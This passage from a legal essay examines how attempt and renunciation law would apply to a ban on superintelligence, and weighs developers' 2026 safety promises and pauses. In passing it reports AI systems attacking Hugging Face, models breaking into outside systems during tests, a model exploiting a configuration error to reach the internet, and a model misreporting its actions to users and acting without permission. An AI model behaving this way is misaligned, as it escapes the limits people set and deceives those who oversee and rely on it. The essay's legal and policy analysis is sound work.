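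Developers normally have a commercial purpose in training ever stronger models, because stronger models sell. But people can have two purposes at once, and a lawful purpose doesn't cancel an unlawful one. A baker who plans to rob a bank and delivers bread there every morning to study the guards is still preparing for the robbery, even though he is also selling bread.

A jury could usefully ask what the company would train if it knew that nobody would ever prove a superintelligence safe. If Birch would train the same models on the same schedule, its hopes for superintelligence do not explain the work. If Alder would cancel half its training runs, those runs were probably meant to bring a superintelligence closer. The answer is only evidence, since Alder might have trained the other half partly to bring a superintelligence closer, even if it would have trained them anyway.

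The case against Alder is strongest if it trains to just below the point at which it expects a superintelligence, leaving a week's work for when the certificate arrives. The closest example in the Code is lying in wait. Birch could train an identical model without committing a crime, which supports Alexander and Kessler's view that purpose is the wrong test for such offences.

### Stopping, and waiting for a better time

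A person who has gone far enough to be guilty of attempt can still escape liability under section 5.01(4) by abandoning the effort. The renunciation must be voluntary and complete. It is not voluntary if he stops because new circumstances have made the crime harder or getting caught more likely. It is not complete if he has only postponed the crime "until a more advantageous time" or switched to a similar target.

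Suppose Alder has been training models on the way to superintelligence and pauses until the auditors are satisfied. A prosecutor would call this a postponement. Rogove had also broken off negotiations, but Coffin found that Rogove was only dissatisfied with the terms and had not had a "change of heart". Coffin added, drawing on the Code's official commentary, that abandonment cannot be "temporary or contingent". Alder's pause is contingent because Alder says it will resume work once safety is proved.

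Alder can reply that a burglar who waits for the owners to go on holiday is waiting for a better chance to steal, while Alder is waiting for the danger to be removed and will never build if it remains. On this view, "advantageous" means advantageous for committing the crime, and a proof of safety makes the result harmless rather than making the crime easier to commit.

Whether this reply works depends on what the ban is meant to prevent. If the legislature objected to any superintelligence, building one would still be the same crime after it was proved safe. Alder would then be waiting until it could more easily justify the crime to its engineers and the public, which is an advantage to a company that wants to build. If the legislature objected only to danger, the reply is sound, but Alder hardly needs it, because a genuine and sufficiently strict safety condition would already have defeated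 the criminal purpose under section 2.02(6), leaving Alder with nothing to renounce.

The reply is stronger for a company that adopts its safety condition late. Suppose a developer at first meant to build superintelligence whatever the danger, and took substantial steps before its directors decided to wait for proof of safety. Under a law aimed at danger, its early work was a criminal attempt. But it has since given up the dangerous project and replaced it with one the law was not meant to prevent. A court could reasonably call the renunciation complete and voluntary if conscience prompted it, but it was not voluntary if the directors changed course because inspectors were about to arrive.

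Even that company could not be sure of the defence in federal court. When *Dworken* was decided, the First Circuit had neither adopted nor rejected it, and Coffin only assumed for the sake of argument that it might exist.

Renunciation is harder for someone charged with conspiracy. Under section 5.03, a conspirator who changes her mind must also thwart the conspiracy. An engineer who had joined Alder's plan and then resigned on principle would not have done enough if her colleagues carried on. She would have to stop the project, perhaps by persuading the directors to drop it or by alerting the authorities in time.

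The renunciation defence would not apply to the model offence, because that offence is complete as soon as a company does the work with the forbidden purpose. A company that gave up superintelligence for good would still be liable for its earlier work, so it has less reason to stop. A legislature could fix this weakness by adding a renunciation defence to the ban.

### The effect on safety research

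If Alder's alignment research is a step in a crime, its lawyers may advise it to close the team or to stop writing down what the research is for. Meanwhile, a competitor with no plan for superintelligence could keep training stronger models to sell. The ban might end some research into controlling advanced AI while leaving much of the advanced AI in place. That research would be badly needed if the ban failed or a country without one built a superintelligence first.

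Supporters of a permanent ban can reasonably reply that Alder has said it will build as soon as it has proof, so helping it obtain the proof brings superintelligence closer. A legislature that wants no superintelligence has no reason to exempt developers who would wait for proof of safety. But this argument applies only to research by people who have decided to build, and a purpose requirement already exempts everyone else.

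In practice, the threat of prosecution might still deter everyone else. A researcher at Birch cannot know what her directors privately want, and a prosecutor may allege that they made up their minds years ago. If the penalty is a long prison sentence, she may prefer to work on something else, even if a jury would probably acquit her.

The best solution is to define exempt safety research by the activity, so that nobody has to prove an innocent purpose. The exemption could cover tests of control and alignment on models below a fixed level of capability, provided a regulator can see the results. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention's allowance for protective work, the exemption would depend partly on something inspectors can measure.

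Such an exemption would protect some of Alder's research even though Alder has resolved to build. Some companies would also label ordinary development as safety work, and the regulator would have to choose the capability limit without a settled measure of how close a model is to superintelligence. These drawbacks seem acceptable, because Alder would still commit the offence if it trained a model above the limit to create a superintelligence.

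## What developers have promised and whether they have kept to it

Alder, Birch and Elm are imaginary, so their directors' intentions were easy to state. A jury trying a real developer would have to infer its intentions from what it had said and from what it had done when keeping its word was against its interests. By December 2026, several leading developers had said they would stop or hold back if they could not proceed safely, and some had since changed their rules, paused training or withheld a model.

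### Companies that say they are building it

Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, states its purpose most plainly. On its website, the company says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". According to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*, Sutskever said that the company would do nothing else until it had built one. He added that he meant safe as in nuclear safety, not content moderation.

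A company whose only planned product is superintelligence, such as Safe Superintelligence, will struggle to offer an innocent explanation for its work. If it learned that nobody could ever prove a superintelligence safe, it would have no other business, such as a chatbot, to justify training more models. Its defence would have to be that it intends to build only a safe one. But that aim doesn't show whether, if safety couldn't be proved, it would stop or build one anyway and hope for the best. Safe Superintelligence plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". It doesn't say on its website who would judge whether safety was ahead, or what would make the company stop.

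Microsoft's position is harder to classify. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025), who runs Microsoft AI, refers to "the superintelligence we're going to build", but also insists that the company is not building one "at any cost, with no limits". He asks, without answering, who should assess whether people would stay in control. He also writes that nobody he has met in industry or safety research has a reassuring answer to how anyone could guarantee that such a system is safe. If Microsoft intends to wait for that answer, it has set itself a demanding condition, but Suleyman doesn't quite promise to wait.

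Microsoft may not be aiming at what a ban would forbid, either. Suleyman wants systems that concentrate on particular fields, with limits on their autonomy. His example is a diagnostic system that solved 85% of a medical journal's hardest cases, where doctors solve about 20% at best. He calls the goal of this work "medical superintelligence", but the latest American definition requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains, and one that outperformed only doctors would not. Prosecutors would have to show what a company meant by "superintelligence", and a company that avoided the word could still have the forbidden purpose.

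Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, which suggests an aim without specifying it. A policy paper from OpenAI defines superintelligence as AI able to outperform the smartest humans "even when AI assists them". The Decoder quotes the paper as adding that "It's already underway". That is partly a forecast about the technology, but OpenAI makes the technology, so the sentence is also evidence of the company's intent.

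### What would make them wait

OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that "no one should deploy superintelligent systems" without being able to align and control them. The condition applies to deployment, so a developer could respect it and still train a superintelligence. The statement is also an opinion about how everyone should behave, which is weaker than a promise by OpenAI.

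Ten months later, OpenAI set conditions on earlier stages of the work. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, committed it to slowing or stopping the development, as well as the deployment, of systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. Lehane also wrote that OpenAI should not pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors unaided, "unless and until it can be done safely". Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes a company post that makes the decision depend on "informed democratic choices" too. This is the strictest condition OpenAI has stated, because it requires the public's agreement even if the engineers are satisfied that the work is safe.

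The day before Lehane's post appeared, however, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was already pursuing recursive self-improvement, while conceding that it did not fully know how to do so safely. Both accounts can be right, because Lehane's condition covers only fully autonomous self-improvement, and he says the company aims to build automated researchers that work under human supervision. But a company could move from supervised to fully autonomous research by removing a little supervision at a time, and it might be hard to say when the condition began to apply.

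In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Amodei (2026) argued that developers should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". He proposed three steps to slow the industry down, but said this did not mean halting training. Anthropic committed only to the first step, letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The second step requires cooperation from other companies, and the third requires cooperation from other governments.

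In his second essay, in November, Amodei called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that his September plan had the same limit, ruling out any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States and its allies. Anthropic's promise to stop if safe AI proved impossible still stands, but thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find out that it was impossible. The objection also matters in court, because jurors can't test a company's intent to stop if it hasn't said what would change its mind.

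Other leaders have made their restraint depend on their rivals. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. A developer who will pause only if everyone else does is, for practical purposes, going to keep building. But Hassabis was answering a question about policy, and his answer doesn't show what he would do on his own with a dangerous design.

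Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trains leading models, thinks research is unlikely to slow. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports his view that companies could instead choose not to release what they develop. A safety condition on release comes too late to affect the model offence, because it applies only after development.

### Rules that give way to competition

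When Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026, Sanders's office accused Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic of failing to take "meaningful steps" to back up their promises to stop or wait.

The accusation is out of date about Anthropic and too sweeping about OpenAI. In 2023 Anthropic made the promise that the senator's office quotes, but it had replaced that promise by the time of the announcement. OpenAI had paused some of its training in August, though people can reasonably disagree about whether a two-week pause is meaningful.

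Anthropic's promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. That month, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This is the best evidence for a prosecutor who wants to show that developers' conditions do not really limit what they intend. A promise to pause is hardest to keep when a rival is close behind, and that is when the new policy lets Anthropic carry on. Suppose a plumber tells his family he never works on Sundays, then gives up the rule the first time a customer offers double pay. He may have believed it when he said it, but he had not yet had to turn down extra pay to keep it.

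In Anthropic's defense, Amodei argues in his September essay that refusing to build AI may leave it to authoritarian powers. A company could sincerely plan to pause, watch its competitors catch up, and conclude that pausing alone would no longer make anybody safer. Changing its mind in 2026 wouldn't make its earlier intention false. This matters legally because the forbidden purpose must exist at the time of the work. Anthropic's new policy is weak evidence of what its directors intended in 2024, but much better evidence of what they have intended since. A company that plans to continue without adequate safeguards whenever the race is close can't claim that its plan excludes the harm. Anthropic did at least publish the change, when it could have kept the old wording and ignored it.

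OpenAI has a similar exception. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly announce any adjustment. The exception is narrower than Anthropic's because a rival has to release a dangerous system, not merely catch up. But it is evidence of what OpenAI would do even if OpenAI never uses it, just as the jury had to decide what Lennon would have done if a driver had resisted, although he never fired his revolver.

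The exception may not last. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework. In the breach, which happened in July, a swarm of OpenAI's own AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

One promise can already be checked. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and Sam Altman then said that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies have since let evaluators in, but thezvi finds that neither has given them the full access it promised, because a real employee sees trade secrets that the companies want to protect. He still thinks the arrangement is worthwhile. This case suggests that these companies keep inconvenient promises in part but drop the parts that threaten their commercial interests.

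The table sets out what each company's statements make conditional, who would judge, and what could override the condition.

| Company | What the condition covers | Who judges | What could override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Deployment in 2025; by September 2026 also development and full recursive self-improvement | Its leadership, though it wants society to decide how far superintelligence should go | A rival's release of a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
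| Anthropic | Development in general | Its leadership, with evaluators watching | A competitor close behind; the prospect of authoritarian states getting there first |
| Microsoft AI | Building, in loose terms | Left open | Not stated |
| Safe Superintelligence | Nothing beyond the word "safe" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta | Development | Meta | Not stated in the words that Sanders's office quotes |
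| Google DeepMind | Support for a pause | Depends on rivals, not on safety | Any rival that carries on |

### The pauses of 2026

The evidence in the developers' favour is mostly recent. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It also began monitoring its models more closely, which Constantin reports has a computing overhead of about 20%. The monitoring may be better evidence of sincerity than the pause, because the company has to keep devoting computing power to it.

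Anthropic cut back in the same month, after its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. It said in its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws its break-out tests exposed and resumed training on 1 October. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later cited this pause as a costly choice. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories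 apply comparable standards.

At the end of September, OpenAI also gave up its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by thezvi, the model was not always honest with users about what it had done and continued tasks without asking permission. Abandoning a finished product is expensive, but this decision is limited evidence of whether OpenAI would refrain from building an unsafe model, because it concerned only the release of a model that already existed. OpenAI also hopes to train later models from the same base. Altman described the decision as normal business, since the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI had a commercial reason to protect those users, because it would lose customers by releasing a bad product.

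The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that in November the company put off the first stage of training its next model from that month to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. Staff who moved to security work found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in the company's internal systems. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, and will wait 14 days before using a new one to help improve its successors.

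Amodei thinks the wait should be 60 to 90 days and wants the law to require it of everyone. The gap between 14 days and 60 gives a rough idea of how far Anthropic is willing to go for safety on its own. This isn't necessarily hypocrisy, since people who vote for higher taxes seldom send the treasury extra money in the meantime. But a jury would want to know what a company will do alone, because its rivals may never agree to do anything.

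Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of the announcement because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see training begin, and the company alone decides when its safety work is finished. Anthropic also kept launching products, including two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. But in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even this critic believes the company postponed something.

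The same commentary quotes Amodei on an earlier and larger sacrifice. He wrote in October that holding back a model called Mythos from February to June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If that is right, it is among the strongest evidence in the developers' favor, since Anthropic's own policy treats such a lead as important. The company held Mythos back just as version 3.0 was taking effect, so it loosened its promise in the same few months that it behaved more cautiously than the new wording required.

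### How much a pause proves

A pause is evidence that a company's condition is sincere only to the extent that an insincere company would have been less likely to pause. Suppose, using invented figures, that jurors start out 50% confident that a company would really wait for proof of safety, and believe that a sincere company would have paused in the circumstances nine times out of ten. If an insincere company would have paused six times out of ten, the pause should raise their confidence to 60%. If an insincere company would have paused only twice out of ten, it should raise their confidence to about 82%. So the jury needs to know what the company gave up by pausing and what else might explain the pause.

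OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. A company with no safety condition might also stop training when its agents are attacking other businesses, if only because its customers and the government are watching. Similarly, stopping out of fear of getting caught doesn't count in a defendant's favour under the law of attempt. Anthropic says its November delay followed no incident, which makes caution a more likely motive. But outsiders can't easily check that delay, and the company got favourable headlines for it less than two weeks after it went public.

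The stakes of these decisions were also small compared with those of deciding whether to build superintelligence. A man who hands in a wallet with £20 in it has shown some honesty, but he might behave differently with a suitcase holding £20 million. A developer about to create a superintelligence would give up far more by stopping than six weeks of training. It might believe that the system could cure diseases and make it the richest company in history, and that a rival would finish within the month. Every pause in 2026 was also temporary. No company had to abandon a project for good because proof of safety never came, as the conditional developer's promise would require.

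A jury can learn more from a broken promise than from a kept one. A company that drops a condition when keeping it would mean giving up little will probably drop it when keeping it would mean giving up a lot, but a company that has kept a condition only in the easier case hasn't shown what it would do in the harder one. So a retreat like Anthropic's in February should count for more than a delay of similar size. However, the danger grows along with the reward, and directors who would take a chance on a flawed office assistant might refuse to risk human extinction.

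None of the promises or pauses was about superintelligence alone. The Responsible Scaling Policy covers models at several levels of ability, and OpenAI's pauses concerned hacking and escapes by systems that nobody calls superintelligent. A jury could use them as evidence of how the directors treat safety conditions generally, but it would still have to decide what they intended to do about the condition on superintelligence.

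Anthropic's next decision could be more informative than its last. If the safety work is still unfinished in January and a competitor has just launched a better model, delaying again would hurt Anthropic's business, which the first delay may not have done.

### What an unqualified promise conceals

A company can also have conditions beyond the ones it states. The law professor Gregory Klass examined this problem for contracts in *A Conditional Intent to Perform* (2009). Someone who makes a promise implies that he intends to keep it, and he may be liable for fraud if he has no such intention. Since promises, like other plans, always have unspoken conditions, the law needs a way to distinguish the harmless ones from the deceptive ones. Klass separates conditions in the foreground of a person's plans from those in the background.

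Suppose a caterer promises to serve a wedding on 5 June. She wouldn't come if her kitchen burned down, but she hasn't planned around that possibility and the couple wouldn't expect her to mention it. They would want to know, though, if she had privately decided to come only if nobody offered her a better-paid booking that day. If she makes the same promise without telling them this, she misleads them, even if no better offer arrives and she caters the wedding.

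A developer might announce, "We will stop if we can't make it safe," while its directors have agreed among themselves to carry on if a rival gets within three months of them. That exception defeats the argument that the safety condition removes the harm. By Klass's reasoning, the directors also mislead the public when the announcement is made, even if no rival ever gets that close.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published their exceptions for rivals, so on this point they have been more honest than the caterer. Their honesty doesn't improve their defence, because the exception weakens the condition whether or not anyone knows about it. But a hidden exception would be worse for the company, because once prosecutors found it, jurors would have reason to distrust everything else the company had said about safety.

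A company that tells investors it will build superintelligence, without mentioning any conditions, implies that it intends to. If it tells legislators that it will build only with proof of safety, one of the two audiences has a false impression of its intent. A prosecutor would compare the two statements. The statement to investors might carry more weight, since securities law punishes companies for misleading investors, while there is usually no penalty for an optimistic blog post.

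### Who has to prove that the promise is sincere

In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove the forbidden purpose, so the developer doesn't have to prove that it meant what it said. If the ban is aimed at danger, then once there was some evidence that the developer's intent was conditional on safety, prosecutors would presumably have to disprove it. A published promise would probably be enough evidence. The costly pauses of 2026 would then help OpenAI and Anthropic a good deal, because even if they don't show that a company would certainly wait, they may leave a reasonable doubt about whether it would go ahead.

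Their published exceptions would hurt them just as much. Prosecutors wouldn't need to guess what a company would do in a close race if its own policy allowed it to continue. Safe Superintelligence has few promises on record and no known pauses, so its sincerity is largely untested, and that doubt would work in its favour. But it has already admitted what it is trying to build, so it would need a court to accept that the word "safe" removes the harm.

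This arrangement makes it easier to convict a company that publishes its exceptions than one whose directors keep them private. Legislators could reduce the advantage of secrecy by requiring developers to publish every circumstance in which they would set their safety rules aside, and penalizing omissions. Evaluators inside the company could compare the published list with what they saw, provided they had the access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised them.

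Legislators could also shift the burden of proof to the developer by making the safety condition a separate defence to the ban. A licensing system would go further, since an applicant normally has to satisfy the regulator before it starts work. Besides a record of pauses, a developer with this burden would need to state in advance which test result would end the project, and give somebody else the power to end it.
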